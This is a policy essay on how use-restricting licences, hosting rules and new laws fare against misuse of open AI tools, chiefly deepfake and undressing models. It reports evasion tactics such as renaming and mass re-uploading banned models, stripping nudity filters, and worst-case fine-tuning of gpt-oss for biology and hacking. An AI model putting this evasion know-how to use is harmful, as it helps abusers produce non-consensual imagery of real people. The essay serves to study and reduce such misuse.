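Behavioural-use licences restrict harmful uses directly. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses), which dates from 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven such licences into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. One restriction covers imitating a real person's appearance or voice without informed consent, which accounts for most misuse of face-swappers and voice cloners.

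These licences may also encourage developers to release models they would otherwise keep private. McDuff and colleagues write that researchers without money for lawyers often had to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. A behavioural-use licence gives them a third option. The public gets a useful model with less abuse if the clauses work, but if they don't, a worried developer has published a model that might have stayed private.

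In January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, up from 1% in September 2022. Later surveys found smaller shares (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025; McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025; *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026).

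| Survey | Models counted | Licences allowing any use | Licences or policies banning named uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 174,163 with a licence | 56% (Apache and MIT only) | 24% (RAIL only) |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 605,367 with a licence | 63% | 19% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | About 650,000 with a licence | 62% | 12% |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026 | The top 500 | 61% | 21% |

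Two surveys from the same year produced different results, probably because the researchers defined their categories differently. The share of models with use restrictions seems to have fallen after early 2024, but the number of such models rose from about 42,000 to between 79,000 and 115,000.

Much of the early growth in the use of RAIL licences came from Stable Diffusion, whose developers chose one. Image generators were the most common kind of model to carry these licences, and they also had the best-documented abuse. Adoption is therefore very weak evidence of whether the licences work.

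### Who reads the terms

A licence clause can work because someone reads and obeys it. Otherwise, it works only if the misuser's copy still includes the clause, someone notices the breach, someone is able and willing to sue, and the court's order reaches the copies already in circulation. If each of these four conditions were met half the time, independently of the others, about 6% of breaches would end in a remedy.

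Companies are the most likely to read and obey licences. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of a movement for licences with ethical conditions, said in a post on the Stack Overflow blog that companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says". David Widder, who wrote the post and had interviewed the face-swap developers, agreed, based on his own experience with such lawyers. He thought anonymous users might have made pornography with the face-swap software regardless of what its licence prohibited. He suggested treating such licences like security measures, which make some harmful uses less likely or harder without preventing them all.

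Most of the known misusers of open tools are hobbyists, schoolboys, fraudsters and spies rather than companies with legal departments. The customers of an undressing website never see the licence of the model behind it, and the licence is unlikely to deter the owner, who has already chosen to offer that service.

### How restrictions disappear

Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of models with the licences of software that used them. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for programs that named them, and checked that each program ran the model it named.

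The program's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of these pairings. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a specialised AI licence, usually one restricting use, and the program's licence had no such restriction. Only 0.4% of the programs that used such a model kept a licence of the same kind, compared with 6.7% for models with non-commercial terms.

These developers may not all have broken the terms. Jewitt and colleagues read the AI licences as requiring every program to pass on the model's restrictions. Two older methods of checking licences found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of pairings, but they were designed for ordinary software and did not account for bans on particular uses. A program that only fetches a model from Hugging Face may also leave the model's terms in force. But someone who downloads the program and sees an MIT licence has no reason to suspect that other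 terms apply.

Restrictions also disappear when people adapt one model into another. Laufer and colleagues found that licences usually became more permissive from the original model to the adapted one, and concluded that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

In an older case, the creators of two training datasets of images of people withdrew them in 2019 after critics raised ethical concerns. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M was for recognising faces, and DukeMTMC was for tracking people across several cameras. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets, a third one, or material derived from them.

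"Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship" found that researchers were still using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC a year after the two collections were withdrawn. A sample of one-fifth of the papers contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in work published in 2020, mostly through derived versions. MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two file-sharing sites. Microsoft had told the press that it took the collection down "because the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to stop using their copies.

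Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only and prohibited redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it, and only three repeated the non-commercial limit. When Microsoft took down the website, it also removed the official copy of the licence, which left the data more available than its licence. In online discussions, developers often assumed that dataset licences don't apply to models trained on the data. One said people believed this "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did."

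Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022, but the study searched by the dataset's name, so it may have missed projects that used a renamed derivative.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Detecting a breach is often harder than tracing a model. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for checking whether people obey use restrictions were "severely lacking". Scanning software can detect that a program contains a certain model, but not whether the owner uses the model to write adverts or to harass a neighbour. McDuff and colleagues suggested hidden watermarks, methods for identifying a model from its behaviour, and public forums for reporting violations. Large companies might be able to monitor their models in these ways, but a university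 group would struggle to.

The best-known breach became public because the people responsible published a paper about it. According to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn, six Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. They trained the model on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could gather intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

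Meta's terms prohibit using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The company told Reuters that the army's use was unauthorised, and that the role of a single outdated model was "irrelevant" given how much China was already investing in AI. Reuters doesn't report that Meta took any action against the researchers, and Meta seems to have had few options. It could not switch off the model, and a lawsuit against a foreign army's research academy would have had little chance of success. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the ban as a challenge the following year.

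Meta's licence banned military use by name, so Meta had clearly foreseen it. It is less clear whether ChatBIT counts as misuse, because breaking a licence does not necessarily harm anyone. Reuters could not confirm what the chatbot could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. A Meta executive doubted that so little training data could have achieved much. The case shows that the ban was weak against a determined state, but not that Llama gave the Chinese army an important new ability.

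### Who could sue, and for what

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a developer who finds someone using its model to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) may have no good way to sue under American law.

An open licence usually depends on copyright. It lets people copy something on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses the permission and can be sued for copying. This works only if copying needs permission. American copyright protects works by human authors, but an automated training process produces a model's weights. The weights are also functional, more like a machine's settings than a novel. Henderson and Lemley therefore think copyright probably doesn't protect them, though courts haven't settled the question.

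The developer could instead claim that the misuser broke a contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the model from a third party may never have done so. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use. Stable Diffusion offered obvious test cases, because its terms prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and many people were plainly making it. Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since many of the developers are among the largest companies in the world and some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free.

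The developers also have little reason to sue, because proving in court that people use their models for abuse would bring them bad publicity. A woman depicted in the images has a much stronger reason, but she isn't normally a party to the licence. When San Francisco's City Attorney sued websites in August 2024 for adapting open models to make non-consensual intimate images, the case relied on state law rather than any model's licence.

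Developers of closed models can enforce their rules without going to court. OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. OpenAI could do this because the developer needed an account to use the model.

### Copies already made

Even after a successful lawsuit, copies of a model could still circulate. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up sending takedown notices for the leaked LLaMA as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

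Developers who use an ordinary open-source licence can't later withdraw permission to use what they've released. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which released the language model WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence and then quickly deleted it because the company had skipped a safety test. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and they were entitled to keep doing so.

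Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that developers could change later. In one of their examples, a developer releases a model that analyses how people move, to prevent accidents at work, and then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use for everyone, or revoke the licence completely, and give users 30 days to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too.

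This would let developers act on what they learn after release, instead of guessing every misuse in advance. It would help most with companies that want to stay within the law. It wouldn't affect someone who ignored the original terms, and Gagnon and colleagues accept that changing the licence files alone would probably not reach every later user.

### The case against use restrictions

Supporters of open source also object to these clauses for reasons other than enforcement. The Open Source Initiative rejects licences that exclude a field of use. Developers disagree about which uses are wrong, and one might want to ban use in war and another use in meat production. A modern program can contain hundreds of components, and nobody could keep track of the conditions if each developer set their own moral terms. The Free Software Foundation fears that people would then turn to proprietary software.

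Licence conditions can also prevent developers from combining software. McDuff and colleagues note that a developer whose work depends on GPL code may not be free to add use restrictions. The faceswap leaders therefore had some grounds for thinking the GPL prevented them from restricting use.

Companies can abuse the power to restrict, too. Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies commonly ban competing uses as well as harmful ones. Stability AI, for example, forbids people to use Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to build a rival general-purpose model. While researchers were testing whether its model infringed copyright, the image company Midjourney threatened to pursue users who did the same. It dropped the threat after the researchers objected. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislators than companies decide which uses to forbid.

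The objection that licence clauses mostly burden honest users is strongest against broad clauses. Some RAIL licences prohibit giving medical advice, which could deter a careful clinic but would not stop a quack who ignores the licence. The objection is weaker against a ban on NCII, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make sexual images of a real person without consent. Even there, the Foundation's prediction that nobody could enforce such bans has held up well so far.

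### GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

A platform can delete a page without proving ownership or finding the misuser. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that in 2019 most of the world's amateur deepfakes ran on code from eight GitHub projects, so GitHub was in an unusually good position to make the code harder to get.

GitHub adopted a rule on synthetic and manipulated media tools in May 2024. The discussion is public in *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, a page by the American campaign group NCOSE, quotes the rule as covering projects "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The rule exempts general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion. GitHub said that when moderators judged a project, they would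 consider "how its intended use is described".

GitHub's test thus depended partly on a tool's stated purpose. One commenter saw a weakness in this and asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else". Another pointed out that Stable Diffusion was a very common tool for deepfakes, so exempting it would leave a large gap. But without the exemption, GitHub would have had to remove software that artists and researchers use every day.

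DeepFaceLab was an early test of hosting rules. Its main developer complained that GitHub was about to remove the project. GitHub told him the project could stay if he removed the links to Mr. Deepfakes, the pornography site that hosted its manual. He warned that such rules would drive developers underground and leave researchers without fakes for training detectors. He also said he would offer his next improvement only to "VIP customers".

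NCOSE wrote in October 2024 that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab. Either this was wrong or the removal was temporary, because Ars Technica found the complete project, though frozen, still available to copy in May 2025. The rule seems to have changed what the page could advertise more than what people could download. That still had some value, because the page's links had led newcomers straight from the code to a community of abusers.

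### Civitai's ban and the Hugging Face copies

Civitai went much further in May 2025 and banned all models of real people, whatever their stated purpose. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors that did not want to be associated with such material. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, counted at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted.

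Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models, and its users organised to save them. Hundreds joined a Discord channel, where they shared software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there, about a tenth of the number deleted. That count excludes private copies and copies on other websites.

The uploaders gave the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so that nobody could tell from a model's page whose face it produced. They also built a separate website where people could search for a deleted model by name and find the copy. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people.

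Punishing people for honest descriptions makes descriptions less informative, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on stated purposes. Uploaders on Civitai had labelled their models with the names of actresses so that people could find them. They stopped once those labels could get a model deleted.

File fingerprints would be harder to disguise. Civitai had calculated a fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) for every model it hosted, and the archivists used these to match the copies with the originals. Hugging Face could check new uploads against the same list. Uploaders could defeat the check by altering each file slightly, but that would take extra work and make their archive harder to run.

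Hugging Face acted mostly in response to complaints. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after journalists sent it links to them, but left others online and did not ban the main uploaders. The company said it was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it.

A year later, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face after the research group AI Forensics reported "virtually no safeguards" against NCII. In the letter, dated 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how the company reviewed the tools it hosted, how many abusive tools it had found and removed, and how a person in a fake picture could report the tool that made it. Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, was the only member to sign. She requested answers by 20 August but did not threaten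 a penalty.

The letter was mainly about Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people run a tool in their web browser. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because shutting down a Space stops everyone from using that copy. The company had reportedly said that it could not filter requests or scan results across the whole platform, and the senator asked whether it had ever tried.

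### Displacement and friction

The re-uploads show that a ban can move models to another site, but the ban may still have reduced use. Suppose 1,000 people a month look for a model of a particular actress, of whom 900 are curious and 100 are determined. If a ban makes 600 of the curious people give up, use falls by 60%, even though every determined person still finds a copy. If 300 of those 600 later find the model through an archive with a good search page, use is still 30% lower than before the ban.

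Those numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much less encouraging. The determined users may do most of the harm, for instance by posting hundreds of pictures or running a website for other people. Someone who wants to target a classmate may never have needed Civitai's collection, which mostly depicted celebrities and internet personalities. Indicator judged in late 2025 that making such images was "as easy as ever", even though Mr. Deepfakes had closed that year.

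Payment processors got Civitai to remove more models in a few weeks than any licence is known to have removed. They didn't have to identify misusers or prove that anyone owned the weights, because they could threaten Civitai's income. Licence clauses gave developers no comparable power over anonymous people running models on their own hardware. But this pressure is risky, because payment companies answer to neither voters nor courts and could use the same power against lawful material. It also works only on sites that need to take payments.

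Download counts would measure the ban's effect better than the number of surviving files does. Hawkins and colleagues counted about 15 million downloads of Civitai's celebrity models by the end of 2024. If the copies on Hugging Face get a few thousand downloads a month, most of that traffic did not move there after the ban, but if they get hundreds of thousands, much of it probably did.

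## What predicts misuse better than the stated purpose?

For tools that imitate real people, five kinds of evidence seem to predict misuse better than the stated purpose: what the tool can do to an identifiable person, how little skill it needs, what happened to the most similar earlier tool, what people ask it to do, and what it does after someone modifies it to cause harm. Rewriting the README would barely affect any of them. Nobody has tested all five on a representative set of releases, so the support for them comes from smaller studies and the histories of known tools.

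### What the tool can do to an identifiable person

Testers can measure this by giving a tool a picture or recording of someone and checking whether it produces something harmful in which the person is still recognisable. AI Forensics did this in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), its study of Spaces, Hugging Face's browser demos. The researchers gave each model behind the leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to undress them, without trying to get around refusals. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

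All nine models powered demos in the image-editing category, so that label could not have predicted which seven would comply.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also looked for safeguards in the demos' code. In June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none screened users' requests or uploaded pictures. A demo without these checks could still be safe if its model refused harmful requests, so they also tested models.

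In August the group built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces that can undress people in pictures. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain that such a test must check that the output is sexual and that the face still matches the one in the original picture. Without the face check, it would also flag sexual pictures of invented adults. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% run on Gradio, a framework that usually lets other programs send requests, so Hugging Face could test most of them automatically. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people, but Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report how often it was wrong.

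They describe three weaknesses in the test. Any cut-off for how closely two faces must match is arbitrary. Some users ask for degrading sexual pictures of clothed women, which a nudity detector would miss. The test also can't catch a tool that makes sexual pictures of a celebrity without an uploaded photo.

A tool's ability to harm an identifiable person doesn't show how many people will use it that way, and some misuse has no identifiable victim at the start. Qwen2.5-Coder can't make a picture of anyone, but attackers used it to write commands for malware.

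### How little skill it needs

A developer can estimate how easy a tool is to use by counting the pictures, minutes and equipment it requires. The face-swapping code of 2017 needed hundreds of pictures of a face, DreamBooth needed three to five, and roop needed one, so each could be used against more people than the last. A more direct measure would be to give the release to ten people who can't program and count how many get a result within an hour. Researchers don't seem to have agreed on a standard test of this kind.

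The skill a tool requires on release day can be misleading because other people may later make it easier to use, as the makers of FakeApp and of the replacement encoder for MegaTTS 3 did. Online forums help spread the knowledge of how to do this. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes an investigation by Kevin Butler and colleagues into how forums circulate the resources and know-how behind illegal images. Developers should therefore estimate the skill needed to use the easiest version that someone else is likely to build.

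Ease of use predicts how many people will misuse a tool better than it predicts how much harm each of them will do. A hacking group with trained staff can do serious damage with a tool that a teenager would find too hard to use.

### What happened to the nearest earlier tool

Before releasing a tool, a developer can look up an earlier one with a similar function and see how people misused it. This takes very little effort. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) partly automates the search by comparing a new AI product with 2,034 recorded incidents. The comparison uses eight features, such as the technology, field of use, intended users and kind of output, along with the wording of the descriptions.

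For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The phishing case is much more useful to a developer who wants to anticipate misuse.

Tang and colleagues built the system from products and incidents recorded up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. The language model GPT-4o chose the system's suggestion over the simpler method's for 128 of them (85%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the test partly measured how well the system reproduced GPT-4o's own judgments. In an earlier check of 50 comparisons, GPT-4o's choices matched a human rater's 86% of the time. These results do not show that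 the products later caused the harms in the suggested incidents.

Predicting a tool's misuse from that of an earlier tool depends heavily on which earlier tool is chosen. If Stable Diffusion's developers had looked at DeepNude instead of copying DALL-E Mini's list of misuses, they might have considered harm to the people depicted. A tool that is the first of its kind may have no useful precedent.

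### What people ask of it

Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook malicious use partly because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The requests people send to a live demo make that behaviour easier to predict. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected such requests by running their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they told users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to. The researchers recorded what users asked for, and every user got an error message instead of an image.

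They collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages they published.

| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 61% of all requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of requests, as one would expect of a tool that needs a single photo. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real and how many AI-generated. Another 27% of requests were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

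Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for the explicit content that such demos handle, because their own demos weren't advertised as sexual and those that are probably get more sexual requests. But 73% could be too high for image-editing tools in general. People can use Gemini or ChatGPT to remove a background, but those who want to undress a colleague will be refused there and have to look elsewhere, so open demos probably attract a disproportionate share of abusers. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the public wants from image editors, but it is still relevant to anyone about to release an open one, because the same people may come looking for it.

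The study also counted requests rather than people. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses. Because every request failed, some users may have reworded theirs and tried again, and each new wording could count as a distinct request. If 50 users each sent ten versions of a sexual request, they would account for 500 of the 789. People with harmless requests may have tried again too, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

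The researchers limited their own exposure to the material by having Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can interpret pictures and text, classify the requests. They checked some of its answers by hand but did not publish an error rate. A few mistakes would hardly change the finding that most requests were sexual. They could change the figure for minors more, because it rests on about 53 requests and a model can mistake a young-looking adult for a child. If Gemma wrongly flagged 2% of the sexual requests about adults as involving minors, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the 53. Bouchaud and Faddoul later put requests concerning children at "up to 4.5%" of the total, slightly below the 4.9% that the original percentages imply.

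The results are good evidence of the demand for undressing on Hugging Face's image-editing demos in mid-2026. They may not apply to people who download models and run them at home, and they don't cover voice cloners or coding models. Demand can also change quickly, as it did with Grok.

Still, a developer could use the same method before publishing a model's weights by hosting the model on its own servers and classifying the requests. If most requests were attempts to undress people, the developer could no longer reasonably call that use unexpected.

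### What it does after hostile modification

A developer that tests only the published version of an open-weight model may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore recommends also testing the ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". One such test is worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer makes a private copy of its own model as dangerous as it can to estimate what an attacker might achieve after release.

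Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI modified the larger one to maximise its abilities in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that test it was one point ahead. An outside organisation, SecureBio, found the two about equal on average. In hacking, gpt-oss did no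 better than o3, and neither succeeded in simulated networks without hints.

The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology. But on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk without greatly advancing what open models could do, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

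The researchers had not modified the rival models similarly, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes their conclusion about gpt-oss's marginal risk more cautious. But the conclusion could still be too optimistic, because their training data was limited, their software tools were simple, and an attacker might find a better approach. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, such as answering questions about laboratory work, and success on these may not mean success in a laboratory.

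Worst-case fine-tuning can only reveal dangers that the developer thinks to test for. OpenAI tested biology and hacking, but people who publish "uncensored" language models most often say they are for general or sexual content. The developer of an image generator could run a much cheaper test by teaching the model an invented person's face, switching off the filter, and checking whether the model would make sexual pictures of that person. This test would probably have shown that the removable filter on the first Stable Diffusion could do little to prevent misuse.

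### Lists of harms written by language models

Asking a language model to list ways people might misuse a tool seems to help its developers think of more possibilities. *Farsight* (2024) tested a system that helps people building AI applications imagine harms. Participants listed about four more harms with it than with a written guide, and the harms had similar ratings for likelihood and severity.

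*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) assessed whether the harms that language models listed were coherent, detailed, relevant and plausible. A small open model trained on news coverage of AI's harms did about as well as a larger model. But a plausible harm may never happen, so neither study shows whether such lists predict actual harms.

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) came closer to checking a model's judgments against events. They took 200 examples from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each one as a description of a system that had not yet gone wrong. Then they asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B whether a particular kind of risk applied. It recognised 199 of the 200 real risks, but it also wrongly flagged 32 of 120 invented cases in which the risk was not supposed to apply. When the researchers reworded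 the claim to say that the risk did *not* apply, the number wrongly flagged rose to 55.

A model that flags risks so readily would raise many false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 possible risks, of which 50 will lead to harm. At the error rates from the original wording, the model would catch about 50 real risks and wrongly flag about 253 others, so only about one warning in six would be correct.

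Tirupathi and colleagues' own system searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. With the reworded claims, it wrongly flagged only 11 cases but missed 23 real risks. One mistake involved a disguised version of the property company Zillow's failed attempt to predict house prices. The system found research describing accurate price predictions and rated the evidence as against the risk. Searching for evidence works poorly for a new kind of misuse because nobody has written about it yet.

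This was not a true test of foresight. The incidents may have been in the model's training data, and the invented cases included easy ones, such as whether a car's lane-changing system would discriminate unfairly. The researchers also named the risk in each question, whereas a developer needs the model to identify it.

Corporate warnings offer a better example of how to check predictions. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about significant risks in dated filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these filings with 1,901 later AI incidents, sorted into the same 24 types of risk. In 55% of the incidents, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies may have foreseen some of the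 missing harms but left them out of warnings to investors because they did not expect them to cost money.

Researchers could test language models in the same way, by saving a model's list of predicted harms on the day a tool comes out and comparing it with documented misuse several years later. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

### Two forecasts from release-day evidence

Roop, a one-photo face-swapper, and pix2pix, a general method for turning one kind of picture into another, show where the five sources help predict misuse and where they don't. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to list possible misuses from the design stage onwards, and to note whether each is an attack on the system or a use of the system to attack someone else. Only the second kind matters here.

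| Source of prediction | Roop in 2023 | Pix2pix in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an identifiable person | Puts anyone's face on someone else's body | None until someone trains it on suitable pictures of people |
| Skill needed | One photo and no training, though installation takes some effort | Programming and a large set of training pictures |
| Nearest earlier tool | DeepFaceLab and the Reddit code, both used for NCII | Photo editors, which could make fake nudes by hand |
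| What people ask for | No log of requests, but a 2019 count had found that 96% of deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography | No log of requests |
| After hostile modification | Works without its nudity check, which anyone can remove | Depends on the training pictures the tester thinks of |

For roop, the evidence supports a forecast that within a year somebody will publish a version without the nudity check, and people will use the tool to make sexual images of private individuals as well as celebrities. The prediction about the nudity check seems to have come true with nsfw-roop, which existed by May 2024. The prediction about sexual images is very likely but unproven, since no documented image has been traced to roop. The forecast also leaves out face-swapping in live video calls, which the later fork Deep-Live-Cam made possible.

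For pix2pix, the evidence supports only a vague forecast that someone might eventually train it on harmful material, though probably not soon. DeepNude appeared two years later. A worst-case test in 2017 could have revealed the danger, but only if the tester had already thought of training pix2pix on nudes.

The five sources give a strong warning about roop and a weak one about pix2pix. The stated purposes would have been much less useful for distinguishing the two, because neither suggests abuse. Roop's developer called it a hobby project for learning about AI, and pix2pix was research.

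This comparison flatters the five sources, because it benefits from hindsight and leaves out any face-swappers that nobody went on to abuse.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend reviewing the list of misuses at least once a year. By early 2018, a developer reviewing pix2pix would have known about the Reddit forum and had a much better reason to think of fake nudes. The method was already public by then, so the developer could not have withdrawn it, but could have warned people or worked on detection.

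## What does the law now expect developers to foresee?

The law expects developers to foresee sexual images of real people and children more than any other misuse, but how much they must foresee depends on the jurisdiction. Courts in Tennessee ask what a tool is primarily for. English courts ask how a reasonable person would see it, and the European Union asks what the tool will foreseeably produce and whether the developer took adequate steps to prevent that. American courts also have general rules for anyone who supplies something that other people misuse. Under those rules in copyright law, a developer can clearly foresee misuse and still not be liable for it.

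### Tools made for a harmful purpose

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024 and protects people's voices as well as their names and pictures. It lets people sue anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The distributor must also have known that the individual had not authorised making that likeness available. Both the artist and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue.

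Because of the words "or function", a developer can't escape the Act just by writing a harmless README. An adapter trained to reproduce one singer's voice has that function whatever its uploader calls it. RVC, the voice converter, probably falls outside the Act because it can learn anyone's voice. It is less clear how a court would treat a single model trained on fifty named singers. *Suspicious Minds*, a commentary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that the Act doesn't define "primary purpose or function".

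The Act's rule on tools requires knowledge rather than foresight. Another clause extends liability to people who "reasonably should have known" of an unauthorised use, but the rule on tools omits those words. A developer who should have foreseen that people would copy a singer's voice, but didn't, is therefore not liable under that rule.

A similar rule could apply across the United States if Congress passes the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The bill concerns "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. According to *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, the bill covers tools "primarily designed" to make replicas of specific real people without their authorisation. Online platforms could limit what they owe by following the bill's takedown rules, but the makers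 of such tools could not.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's deepfakes bill is not law. Her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) announced on 18 June that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

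### How a reasonable person would see the tool

Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", which include realistic fake nudes. Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99*, a developer has made, adapted or supplied something for that use if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think so. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

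A court can therefore consider more than the developer's own description of a tool, and prosecutors don't have to prove what the developer privately wanted. The section doesn't list the relevant circumstances, but they could presumably include the tool's name, its example pictures, and the websites it links to. It would have been hard to explain to a jury why DeepFaceLab's page sent newcomers to a pornography site for the manual.

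The offence covers tools for making intimate images of anyone, including people who consent. To have a defence, the developer must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The section doesn't define which steps are reasonable for code that anyone can edit.

Volunteers are not exempt. A "thing" under section 99 includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which seems broad enough to cover a file of weights that nobody has built into an app. If an organisation commits the offence, managers who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen are guilty too. This applies to companies and to unincorporated associations, which might include an organised open-source project.

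Hosting platforms have more protection. A platform that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was such a generator and promptly removes it once it finds out. A site that waits for complaints and acts on them quickly would therefore be within the law.

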